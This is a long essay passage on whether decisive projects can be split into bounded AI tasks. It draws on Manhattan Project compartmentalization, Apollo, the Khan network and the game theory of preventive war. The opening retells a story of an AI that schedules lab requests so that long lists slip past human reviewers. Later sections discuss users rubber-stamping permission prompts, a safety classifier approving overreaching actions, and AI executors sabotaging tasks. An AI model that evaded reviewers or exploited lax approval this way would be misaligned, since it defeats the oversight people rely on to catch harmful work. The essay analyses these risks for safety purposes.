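Soares describes a problem he calls deep deceptiveness, in which harmless steps combine inside a single system. In his story, developers have trained an AI to drop any thought that leads towards deceiving people. The AI sends experiments to a biology laboratory and notices that long lists of instructions cause long delays. The delays happen because people are reviewing the lists, but the AI's training stops it from pursuing that thought.

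The AI therefore treats the delays as an ordinary technical obstacle. It works out which lists cause them, represents the situation as a network of points and lines, and searches the network for a solution. It finds that it should send about a dozen small requests first, and then the long list on a particular weekday. The AI has got past its reviewers using methods that also help it play strategy games and route network traffic.

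Soares admits that the story is fanciful and expects real cases to look stranger. He argues that avoiding review really would help the AI finish its work, and that a system good at discovering useful facts will keep discovering this. Developers can train it not to think openly about deception. But to block every indirect route to deception, they would have to stop it from looking at problems in new ways, which would make it far less capable. He thinks they must either ensure that deception really wouldn't serve the AI's goals, or understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless methods are combining into something harmful.

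A commenter replied that the AI in the story cares about finishing the experiments but not about being honest. If it cared about honesty as much, it would use the same ingenuity to avoid misleading anyone. The commenter considered it an open question how developers could reliably give an AI that concern.

Short tasks with separate rewards might remove an AI's motive for avoiding review. But a planner could assign the same steps one at a time, starting with a study of what delays the laboratory, then a network model of its requests, and then the fastest schedule. Each task is reasonable and nobody intends to deceive anyone, yet the laboratory could still end up with a schedule that bypasses its own reviewers.

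### People who approve every step

Reviewers often approve almost everything, so nobody needs to get around them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly. Gwern predicted that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they will check its answers. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests in an early count by Anthropic, and 97% in figures it published in August 2026. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that people are careless.

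Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers programming work in a test environment, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

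The testers were probably less careful because they weren't protecting their own work, and Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing human approval with its own product. The decline from 17% to 5% is more informative than the overall rate, because the setting was equally artificial throughout. But the decline may partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly see more requests.

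An engineer with a day to examine one sensor should do much better than a tester clicking through commands. But dividing the work into smaller tasks makes the two jobs more alike, because the engineer has more decisions to make and each seems less important. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some probably just wanted a different plan, so these figures don't measure how well users spotted danger, but they do suggest that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

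The programme could therefore let a classifier check the small steps while people review the plans, although Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. In an earlier Anthropic test, however, the classifier allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the cases Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. After a few thousand tasks, there will nearly always be an earlier approval that looks similar.

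## Large projects built from limited jobs

An AI system that sees one task and a page of notes is in much the same position as a worker on a secret project. People have already completed enormous projects by dividing them into limited jobs for workers who knew little about the whole. These projects offer some evidence about whether small pieces of work can add up to a decisive result, and about what goes wrong when workers don't know the purpose.

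The closest precedent is the Manhattan Project, the Second World War programme that gave the United States its four-year monopoly on atomic bombs.

### Half a million workers

In late 1942, the atomic bomb still existed mostly on paper. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to show how fast the project grew. It employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Because people kept leaving, the total who had worked on the bomb by August 1945 was much larger, and Wellerstein estimates it at about half a million, or one American in 250. The project cost $2 billion, slightly less than 1% of what the country spent on the war.

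At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, an average of 17% of the construction workers left each month. If everyone was equally likely to leave, about 11% of a crew (0.83¹²) would have remained after a year. The work continued because newcomers could learn most of the jobs quickly, so the planners didn't need any particular worker to stay or to approve of the aim.

Illness was the most common reason that construction workers gave for resigning from Hanford, the site in Washington State that made plutonium. It accounted for 26% of the total, and complaints about wages for 2%. None of the listed reasons, which add up to 100%, was an objection to building a bomb, although "moving to another location" could cover many motives. Few of these workers can have known that they were helping to build one.

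General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, deliberately gave each worker only the information that worker's own job required, a policy called compartmentalization. According to Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, he wanted each person to know as little as possible about the project as a whole. Dividing the work didn't require this secrecy, since a project can give people small jobs and still tell them what the jobs are for.

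### The Oak Ridge operators

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, but the Hiroshima bomb needed the lighter and much rarer uranium-235. At Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, 1,152 machines called calutrons used magnets to separate the two. About 10,000 young women ran them by watching meters and adjusting dials. According to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*, managers gave the women no clue about what they were working on. Several remembered colleagues disappearing from their jobs, often after asking too many questions. The plant produced 140 pounds of uranium-235 in 1944 and 1945, enough for one bomb.

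The operators did this job better than people who understood it. The US Department of Energy describes a contest in which they beat a group of scientists. When something went wrong, the scientists tried to work out why, while the operators told a supervisor. Both agencies are proud of this story and may be exaggerating the women's advantage, but the explanation is plausible. The operator's job was bounded and easy to check because somebody had already decided what each meter should read and what to do if the reading was wrong.

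This is good evidence for assumption 1, but only for work that somebody has already turned into a procedure. The operators could not have invented the calutron by watching dials. Similarly, the small model that solved the Towers of Hanoi could not have found its strategy by making single moves.

According to the Tennessee Encyclopedia, Ruth Huddleston, one of the operators, told an interviewer that she knew only that she was helping to win the war. She was at work when she heard about Hiroshima. At first she was glad, because her boyfriend would be coming home. Then she heard how many people had died, and she didn't like having had a part in it, though she also thought somebody had to do it. She might have made the same choice in 1944 if she had been given enough information to make one.

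### Open discussion at Los Alamos

The scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico had no procedure to follow because they were still working out how to build a bomb. Groves wanted compartmentalization there too. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory, and others insisted that people couldn't do science that way. They won considerable openness inside Los Alamos, according to Truthout. The Nuclear Museum notes, for example, that the scientists held weekly colloquia.

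Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the project's spending, compared with 63% for Oak Ridge and 21% for Hanford, according to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). Oppenheimer's exception therefore applied where people still had to discover what the tasks were, while most of the money went into industrial work. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, emphasizes that Groves saw the scientists' contribution as crucial but only one of many critical components. Groves was also managing tens of thousands of builders, and may have thought the rule was worthwhile even though it irritated physicists.

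Even at Los Alamos, the openness didn't extend to everyone. Geoffrey Chew, who did calculations for the mathematician John von Neumann, punched keys and drew curves without understanding what the equations were for, according to the Nuclear Museum.

### What Szilard thought secrecy cost

The physicist Leo Szilard had worked on the chain reaction since before the army took over. *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944) lists complaints he planned to raise with Vannevar Bush, who had directed the earlier uranium research. Szilard thought the worst consequence of the administrators' attitude was that scientists couldn't discuss the important issues with each other.

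Szilard's best example came from Columbia University, where he and Enrico Fermi were studying how uranium atoms split while Harold Urey was studying how to separate the two kinds of uranium. From the autumn of 1940, the rules stopped the groups from exchanging views freely. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant measurements, but they didn't realise that a small bomb was possible with separated uranium. A few British physicists, who were free to discuss both subjects, did, and the British government told the Americans in mid-1941. Separate teams in the national programme could miss an attack in the same way.

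Szilard also thought it more likely than not that if scientists had been better informed, they would already have found faster and cheaper ways to separate uranium. Nobody can tell in advance who will have such an idea, so a planner can't know whom to assign the task to. Szilard therefore wanted to give the basic facts to many people who might think of one.

The administrators also sometimes forbade a task that later turned out to be essential. In September 1942, they told the Chicago scientists not to develop plutonium reactor cooling systems that couldn't reach industrial scale early enough. A few months later, the chemical company DuPont chose the water-cooled design for its plant. Szilard says the design was available to DuPont only because somebody had disobeyed.

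Szilard was not a neutral witness, because the project had refused to support a cooling system he proposed. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* describes how security officials also doubted his loyalty. He was too pessimistic about some of the technology. He gave the Hanford reactors little more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time and doubted that one of the Oak Ridge plants had even that chance, but the reactors and the plant both worked. Nobody can measure how much time a more open project would have saved. His account of the missed bomb is more convincing, because in it he admits that he failed to see what his own measurements meant. He also did not oppose secrecy in general. According to the historian Spencer Weart, the first arguments over nuclear secrecy, in 1939, centered on Szilard himself.

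### Feynman's computing group

*Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman's memoir of his years at the laboratory, describes a smaller and more measurable drawback. The theorists needed to predict what would happen inside an exploding bomb. This took far too much arithmetic for people with desk calculators, so they used IBM machines that read numbers from punched cards.

While the team waited for the IBM machines to arrive, they tested the method with people. Each woman in a room did a single operation on a calculator, such as cubing a number, and passed the card to the next. Feynman says this was much faster than having each person do every step. It matched the speed the team had predicted for the machines, although the women, unlike the machines, got tired.

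The army then supplied bright young soldiers with engineering ability to run the machines, but told them nothing. They punched in numbers they didn't understand, and the group finished three problems in nine months. When Feynman took over, Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain what the numbers meant. The soldiers were thrilled. They began inventing better methods and working at night without supervision, and they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate.

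Feynman gave his figures long after the war, as part of a good story, so they need checking. In *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, Archer (2021) thinks the talk probably took place in April 1945. He says the group had been completing less than one problem a month, and then completed 12 in the four months from April to July. That confirms Feynman's figure of three a month after the talk. But if the earlier rate was only just below one a month, the work became a little over three times as fast, rather than nine times as fast as Feynman's figures imply.

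IBM's improved multiplying machines had also come into use in November 1944. The previous manager, who according to Feynman had neglected the group because he was having too much fun with the machines, left in January 1945. Much of the gain came from running up to three problems at once on cards of different colours, so fewer machines stood idle. We can't separate the effect of knowing the purpose from the effects of a new manager and more practice.

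But some of the improvements clearly depended on understanding the calculation. The operators noticed that a mistake on one card at first affected only the cards near it, so they recalculated ten cards around the mistake while the full set of 50 kept going, then replaced the bad ones. Dividing a known calculation into tiny steps had worked well with people who did only one operation each, but finding a better way to organise the steps was much easier for people who knew what they were calculating.

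### A danger that neither site could see

Feynman also describes how secrecy nearly caused an accident. The staff at Oak Ridge couldn't correctly measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, even with written instructions from Los Alamos. The army wanted to keep Los Alamos's knowledge in one place, but the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on seeing the staff's work in person. He saw workers moving a large container of uranium dissolved in water, and when he asked, they said they would handle the purified uranium the same way.

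The army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never hold that much. It didn't know that water slows neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium. Feynman recalls that in water, a hundredth as much uranium could start a chain reaction. The reaction wouldn't explode like a bomb, but its radiation could kill the people nearby.

The scientists at Los Alamos knew the physics and the staff at Oak Ridge knew the plant, so neither group could see the danger alone. When Feynman inspected Oak Ridge, he found that Segrè had noticed the boxes of uranium in one room but not those on the other side of the wall. An inspector who checked each room separately might have approved both.

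The officers wanted Feynman to tell the Oak Ridge engineers what to do without explaining how neutrons work. He refused, because he thought nobody could follow safety rules without understanding the reasons for them. A colonel considered this for five minutes and gave in. The engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the plant.

Feynman is the hero of this story and has probably polished the dialogue, but the danger was real. In 1958, a solution of enriched uranium started a chain reaction at Y-12, and several workers received serious doses of radiation.

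The story counts against assumptions 2 and 3. The staff couldn't check their own product without help from people who knew more about it. A series of handling steps that looked safe could have killed them, and they avoided this only because somebody broke the rule that kept the two sites apart.

### Spies and a resignation

Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project limited what an operator at Oak Ridge could reveal, but it did little to limit Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The project needed some people who understood how the whole bomb worked, and any of them could give away most of the secret.

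Groves knowingly took risks of this kind. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, transcribes a letter in which Groves admits clearing people despite considerable doubt about their loyalty, generally because the project couldn't do without their knowledge. Wellerstein thinks he probably meant people like Szilard, who wasn't a spy. Groves also understood that outsiders can assemble a secret from harmless pieces. In his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he calls this a prime source of knowledge for every intelligence organisation.

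Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, joined because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he explains why he left. At a dinner in March 1944, he heard Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. Late that year, he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

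The security officers at Los Alamos had a thick file that accused Rotblat of being a spy. He says he easily showed it was worthless. The head of intelligence still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his official reason was worry about his wife in Poland. Many of those colleagues had also joined because of Germany. He later found that their most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers.

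Rotblat's departure may not have been entirely his own decision. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the British partly pushed him out because they were removing non-British members from their team to calm a diplomatic dispute. Rotblat had also stayed for more than eight months after the dinner.

In either case, the project continued without him. Needing many people's cooperation protects against abuse only if a refusal stops the work or warns somebody else. Rotblat's refusal did neither, because the laboratory could replace him and he couldn't explain his reasons. Szilard instead tried to reach President Roosevelt. According to the CERN Courier, he prepared a memorandum in March 1945 about the bomb's long-term consequences, and Albert Einstein wrote to ask Roosevelt to see him. Roosevelt died in April, before they could meet.

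The scientists' tasks hardly changed when the German threat disappeared. A calculation about neutrons is the same whether the planners want to deter Hitler, attack Japan or frighten the Soviet Union. Arjun Makhijani interviewed scientists from the project, who recalled no discussions of targets among themselves until well into 1945. A reviewer checking one task at a time could therefore not have noticed that the planners' aim had changed. This illustrates the problem with assumption 4. Groves was evidently an able planner, but even people who knew they were making a bomb had little say in what he and the politicians did with it.

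### Apollo

The Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon in 1969, also divided its work, but it told everyone involved what the work was for. By NASA's usual estimate, about 400,000 people and 20,000 companies and universities took part. Boeing built the rocket's first stage, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third, while Grumman built the lander.

NASA put great effort into integration, the job of making all these parts work together. Where two companies' parts met, the companies had to agree on a document that fixed the shared dimensions, voltages and signals, and neither could then change its side alone. Managers reviewed proposed changes for their effects on the rest of the spacecraft, and NASA hired some companies largely to check how other companies' work fitted together. These measures brought the system closer to being nearly decomposable, because each team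 had to know only a few agreed facts about the parts that connected to its own.

A mismatch still nearly killed the crew of Apollo 13 in 1970. The heater in one of the oxygen tanks had safety switches that could handle 28 volts, the spacecraft's voltage. In 1965, the main contractor had changed the specification so that the heater could also run on 65 volts from launch-site equipment. The tank's manufacturer didn't change the switches, and nobody at either company or at NASA noticed. Similar tanks had flown safely because their switches had never needed to open at the higher voltage. Before Apollo 13's launch, the ground crew ran the heater for hours to empty a tank that wouldn't drain normally. The switches welded shut, the tank overheated, and the insulation on its wires burned away. The tank exploded on the way to the Moon.

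Everyone involved in this mistake knew the purpose and could ask questions, so openness doesn't guarantee that safe parts will be safe in combination. Openness probably did help save the crew, because engineers from several companies could start working together within hours without first needing permission to learn what the others had built.

Apollo is the strongest support here for assumption 1. Landing on the Moon was a threshold outcome that depended on millions of parts, many of them new, and people managed to divide the work. The landing didn't settle who could shape what followed, so it wasn't decisive in the sense that matters for AI. Apollo also had no enemy looking for the one cable or password that two teams had overlooked.

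### A centrifuge part from Malaysia

The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan helped Pakistan build its bomb and then sold nuclear technology to other countries through a network of middlemen. One customer was Libya, which wanted centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The network ordered components from ordinary companies, some of which later said they hadn't known what the components were for.

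The Malaysian police published findings on one of these suppliers, Scomi Precision Engineering of Malaysia (SCOPE). American and British intelligence officers visited the police on 10 November 2003, according to the *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). Centrifuge parts had been found on a ship bound for Libya, and The Washington Times (2004) reported that SCOPE's name was on the wooden boxes. A summary of the *Malaysia Police Report into AQ Khan network* (2004) names B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, as the man who allegedly used SCOPE to make the parts. The police also identified seven European and Turkish members of the network, according to The Star's *Loose network of seven plotters* (2004).

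The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law and had not known that its components belonged to a centrifuge for Libya, according to Malaysiakini's *Najib hopes report will end claims of Malaysian nuclear tie*. The national police chief had already said that the company lacked the technology and expertise to build a centrifuge, The Star reported in *Firm under probe over sale of centrifuges* (2004).

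This conclusion calls for caution. The prime minister had ordered the investigation and publicly called the components "generic", and his son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, as Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* reported. A company can also recognise a suspicious part without being able to build the whole machine. But the police may well have been right, since many centrifuge components have other uses.

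If they were right, a check on SCOPE's own job would have found a legal order that the company filled competently. This is further evidence against assumption 3. The network gave each factory a job that looked legitimate by itself, as GTG-1002 later did with copies of Claude.

The network didn't give Libya a bomb, though. Libya abandoned its programme in December 2003 without a working enrichment plant. Buying parts was easier than assembling them, and a network that hides the purpose from its suppliers can't ask them to help with assembly. Groves had the same problem with secrecy at Oak Ridge, but he could send Feynman to tell the staff what they needed to know.

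### How far the analogy holds

In all three cases, a small group of people knew the aim and held the plan. The cases therefore support the idea that able people can direct large numbers of workers who each see very little of the project. They provide almost no evidence about a sequence in which an AI holds the plan and the officials only approve its steps, because nobody has completed a project of this size that way.

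We also know about these cases for reasons that make them unrepresentative. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous because they succeeded, and the Khan network because investigators caught it. If 50 countries had attempted something similar and 48 had quietly failed, historians could still describe the two successes without knowing how often such projects succeed. The Soviet bomb project also succeeded, with about 600,000 people by estimates that Wellerstein cites, a similar share of the population. But the Soviets already knew that a bomb was possible and had stolen some of the plans, so theirs wasn't an independent attempt.

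For the same reasons, history offers little support for assumption 5. The Manhattan Project lasted about three years after the army took charge, longer than the two years Yudkowsky would allow. It finished ahead of Germany's project, but the Germans had already given up on theirs.

AI executors could make such a project faster and cheaper, but perhaps by less than people expect. If AI had done all the work at Los Alamos for free, the Manhattan Project would have saved only 4% of its budget and still have had to build Oak Ridge and Hanford. The gain would have been much larger if AI had also found a simpler way to separate uranium, as Szilard thought better-informed scientists could have done, but that would have required telling it what the uranium was for.

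The programme may not be able to hide its purpose from an AI. Huddleston had no reason to know how an atomic bomb works, but a language model trained on the published physics might recognise uranium enrichment from a few dial settings. The programme would then get some of the benefits Feynman describes, since an AI that understands the purpose can suggest better methods. The AI could also refuse to continue, which the Oak Ridge operators had no basis for doing. But an AI with aims of its own would know which tasks were worth sabotaging, so short tasks and empty contexts would give the programme much less protection than it had hoped.

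Refusals would also work differently. Half a million people differ in experience and beliefs, so some will probably object to almost any order. Copies of one model, however, are likely to react alike, so the whole programme may stop at once if the model objects. If its developers have trained it to comply, perhaps no copy will object.

People in the Manhattan Project could ask questions, refuse, leak secrets or leave, and their independence sometimes helped the planners. For example, the water-cooled reactor was ready for DuPont because scientists had ignored an order to drop it. Developers who want safe AI executors are mostly trying to build systems that would have obeyed that order. A programme that used such systems would face less risk from its workers, but its planners would have to be right more often than the administrators of 1942 because the systems wouldn't disregard a mistaken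 order.

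## How rivals respond to a long, visible sequence

Groves hid the purpose of the work from most of the people building the bomb, though not from Soviet spies. Secrecy would be harder for the national programme. To complete 3,000 tasks in two years, it would have to build large data centres, hire specialists, order parts and test equipment outdoors. Other countries would have two years to work out what the tasks are for, whereas a single powerful AI that carried out the whole plan might finish before any of them noticed.

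Rivals can combine traces that may each look innocent, just as harmless answers can be combined. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 10% chance that the programme is meant to build a defence nobody can match, and a 90% chance that it is meant only to maintain the grid. The rival then notices a new data centre, advertisements for radar engineers, a huge order for one type of sensor, and a test at a closed military range. If each of these is independently three times as likely under the more ambitious explanation, the odds of that explanation rise from 1:9 to 81:9, and the rival is now 90% sure of it.

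### What a rival can do

A rival that has worked out the aim could imitate the programme. Choosing the tasks is often the hardest part of dividing a goal into tasks, so a stolen task list would save the rival much of the work. Imitation does no harm if the aim is for every country to have a secure grid, but it defeats a programme meant to build a defence no rival can match.

The rival could also try to overtake the leader. In the earlier example, the AI finished a task in one hour and then waited eight working hours for a review. At that pace, 3,000 tasks take 600 working days if the programme runs five at a time. A rival that used the same list but skipped every review would need about 67 working days, so it could start 500 working days late and still finish first. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, models the decision to accelerate towards AGI as a trade-off between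 the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks. A long, careful sequence makes acceleration more tempting because the leader is easier to catch.

Or the rival could bargain, for instance by offering trade or security guarantees if the programme stops or shares its results.

If bargaining fails, sabotage is a less drastic option than war. The rival could corrupt the programme's software, damage its equipment or target its staff. According to Georgia Tech, at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to hold back nine national nuclear programmes. The last option is an open military attack.

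### A promise nobody can enforce

War destroys things that both sides want, so it is puzzling that governments fight instead of agreeing on roughly what a war would have given them. One answer the political scientist James Fearon gave in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) is that states may be unable to commit themselves to a deal. Powell developed that answer into a general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

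Suppose two countries are dividing a benefit worth 1 each year, such as territory or trade. The country with the programme would win a war with probability p, and the winner would keep the whole benefit from then on. War destroys a fraction d of the benefit. On average, fighting would give the country with the programme p(1 − d) a year and its rival (1 − p)(1 − d).

If p is 0.3 and d is 0.1, war has an expected value of 0.27 for the programme's country and 0.63 for the rival, a total of 0.90. A peaceful division shares out the whole 1, so any deal that gives each side at least its expected value from war is at least as good as war for both.

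Suppose the finished defence will raise the programme's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. From then on, its country can demand 0.63, the amount it could expect from a war, and leave the rival with 0.37. The officials may sincerely promise never to do this, but no court can hold a future government to that promise. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. A patient rival therefore does better by fighting now for 0.63 a year than by settling for 0.37 later.

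Powell's condition for this kind of war, when both states care a great deal about the future, is

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the growing side's chance of winning from one period to the next. The left side is what the rival loses by waiting for one period, and the right side is what both countries save by staying at peace. In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the right side is 0.1, so the rival attacks.

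### One leap or eight steps

If the programme gains the same 0.4 in eight yearly steps of 0.05, the left side is only 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 each year, which is less than 0.1, so the condition never holds. A war in the first year would still give the rival 0.63 a year. But if it waits, next year's deal can leave it with 0.685, because the programme's country will be only slightly stronger. The rival can make the same comparison every year, and each time another year of peace looks better than war.

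Gradual progress can provoke less resistance from rivals than a sudden jump to the same outcome. This is an advantage of dividing a decisive goal into small tasks, but it is unrelated to the AI's safety.

The rival still ends up with 0.37, though, and by then a war would give it only 0.27. A government that looked further ahead would have noticed this at the start. Suppose each year's deal gives the programme's country what it could expect from fighting that year. Over the first five years, the rival gets 3.20 from peace and 3.15 from a war begun at the start. Over six years, it gets about 3.71 from peace and 3.78 from war. The rival therefore does better by attacking at the start if it plans six or more years ahead, and by waiting if it plans over a shorter period.

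Krainin (2015) shows more generally that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. The programme's country might prolong the peace by making larger concessions while it is still weak. But it can't rely on small steps to keep the peace if everyone can see where they lead.

Small tasks also don't guarantee small shifts in power. If the defence is a threshold outcome, the first seven steps might add nothing and the eighth might add the whole 0.4, so the rival would still face one large shift.

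Powell discusses a similar problem in Fearon's model of two states bargaining over territory that provides military strength. If strength grows smoothly with each piece of land, the weaker state makes a long series of concessions and nobody fights. A mountain pass may change this, because whoever holds it suddenly becomes much stronger. Powell finds that when war destroys a fixed share d of the benefit, the jump in strength has to be at least d/(1 − d) to ensure a war, or about 0.11 in this example. Small irregularities don't matter much, but a final component that makes the whole defence work probably would.

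War can also become attractive when nobody's long-run strength is changing. Suppose whichever side strikes first raises its chance of winning by 8 percentage points and lowers the other side's by the same amount. A government that chooses to talk gives that advantage to its opponent. Powell's condition becomes 2f(1 − d) > d, where f is the gain from striking first. Here the left side is 0.144, which exceeds d, so each side has reason to attack before the other does. Data centres that are easy to sabotage could put two AI programmes in this position.

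### Guessing how far the other side has got

The calculations so far assume that the rival knows how quickly the programme is advancing. In practice, it has to guess, and its guess determines whether it attacks. For the same reason, *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* argues that research on past wars needs to measure what leaders expected as well as how power actually changed.

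Suppose the rival can't tell whether the programme is about to gain the whole 0.4 or has stalled for good. If it gives the gain a probability q, it expects to lose q × 0.36 by waiting. This loss exceeds 0.1 once q is above about 28%. The rival could therefore start a war over a programme that had probably stalled. It could also wait and discover too late that the defence was finished.

Showing the rival everything might not help. Britain was very unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. Powell points out that Britain became readier to fight as it became more certain about what he wanted. If the programme does aim at dominance, an honest account of its progress gives the rival better grounds to attack.

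Waiting is also expensive if the rival has to keep matching the programme. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. Suppose a disputed benefit is worth 1 a year, and a country holds half of it but must spend 0.2 a year on defending it, which leaves 0.3. If the country has an even chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of the benefit, it can expect 0.45 from fighting, because victory would end the need for the spending. Eisenhower never started that war, but a defence that grew every month for years could put a rival's government under the same pressure.

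### Salami tactics and the fait accompli

A government that wants to gain a lot without provoking a response can keep each step small. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed these "salami tactics" in *Arms and Influence* (1966), with the example of a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, then wades a little. No single step seems worth a fight to his parents, and eventually they are shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

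The yearly steps of 0.05 have this structure. The rival loses 0.045 with each slice but would lose 0.1 by resisting. The usual defence is to choose a line in advance and promise to fight if the other side crosses it, so that the argument is about the line rather than one thin slice. This works best with a conspicuous line, such as a river or a first nuclear test. Such a line would be much harder to find in a list of 3,000 tasks, and a threat to go to war over the 1,400th sensor design would not be very believable.

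In a fait accompli, unlike a gradual sequence, one side makes the whole change before anyone can react, so the other must accept it or take the first violent step to reverse it. War on the Rocks contrasts gradual probing below an opponent's "red lines" with Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, a fait accompli that was neither gradual nor coercive.

The political scientist Dan Altman found in 2017 that states have taken territory far more often this way than by making threats. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), he counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarises his later finding that large conquests have become rarer since 1945, while small, targeted seizures have continued. Challengers now more often take a small region and then try to avoid a war over it.

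A sequence of bounded tasks could combine the two tactics. The preparations would be thin slices, and switching on the finished defence would be the fait accompli. The seizures Altman studied give only limited reason to expect this to work, because a state that loses a small region can still resist next time. A rival that expects a defence to settle the balance of power permanently has much more reason to act before somebody switches it on.

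### The debate over China's bomb

Nuclear programmes are a useful test of this theory because they take years, other countries can see parts of them, and the finished weapon can change the balance of power quickly.

In the early 1960s, President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear facilities or sending paramilitary teams to destroy them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. Kennedy's aides and CIA officials also discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001). In 1963, Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman raise the Chinese programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Historians still disagree about whether Kennedy was seeking a joint military attack.

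State Department analysts were less alarmed. An October 1963 study described a Chinese bomb as having "direct military value" for deterring attacks on China's own territory, according to a National Security Archive posting. The analysts thought even intercontinental missiles would not remove the basic imbalance between the two countries. They expected China's border clashes and support for revolutions to continue much as before, and concluded that "present policies require no change". The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes this passage and gives the study much of the credit for American restraint.

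Others thought the bomb would matter more. Jaeger and Weiner (1963) warned in *Military Aspects of a Study of the Implications of a Communist Chinese Nuclear Capability* that it could create political pressure on the United States to limit its response in a crisis. American officials could see that the programme was advancing, but they disagreed about how much a finished bomb would change, which is the size of Δ in Powell's condition. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

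China remained at risk of attack after it acquired nuclear weapons. During a border crisis in 1969, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities.

### Osirak and its disputed effect

The French-supplied Osirak reactor was the centrepiece of Iraq's nuclear programme. Iranian aircraft damaged it slightly in 1980, at the start of the Iran-Iraq War. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

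Whether this delayed an Iraqi bomb is much less certain. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) note that Israel benefited indirectly when France refused to help the Iraqi programme afterwards. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann cite articles on the supposed success by two of the sceptics, the political scientists Dan Reiter and Richard Betts.

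The sceptics can make a good argument from what happened after the 1981 raid. The raid destroyed the most visible part of Iraq's nuclear programme, and the rest became harder to find. Iraq moved towards enriching uranium, partly with electromagnetic machines that worked on the same principle as Oak Ridge's calutrons. When American aircraft attacked the programme in 1991, they missed some facilities because the United States didn't know where they were, or that they existed.

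Osirak was also officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, but Israel judged it by what Iraq might do with it. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have produced several bombs if Israel had not acted. Rivals could judge a programme that calls itself defensive in the same way.

### The strikes on Iran

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear facilities was less likely than press coverage implied. They noted that attacks on nuclear sites had typically occurred between countries with a history of direct war, which Israel and Iran lacked. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have hidden others, and had the experts to rebuild what it lost.

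Israel attacked Iran on the night of 12 June 2025. According to The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?*, Israeli aircraft struck nuclear facilities, senior military leaders and nuclear scientists. American bombers joined the campaign on 22 June.

The attack doesn't really refute the earlier analysis. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct missile and air strikes in 2024, so they now had the history of open conflict that Fuhrmann and Kreps had found missing. But the attack does show that spreading a programme over many sites doesn't make it safe. Iran's programme had been running for decades, which gave rivals many opportunities to study it and prepare.

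Attacks of this kind can endanger people far from the target. Beyond Nuclear International's *Nuclear costs of the Iran War* (2026), an article on an anti-nuclear campaign site, describes Iran's Bushehr power plant as a potentially catastrophic target. That danger should make governments more reluctant to attack working reactors. A data centre contains no radioactive fuel, so a government might find an attack on one easier to justify.

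### How often rivals attack

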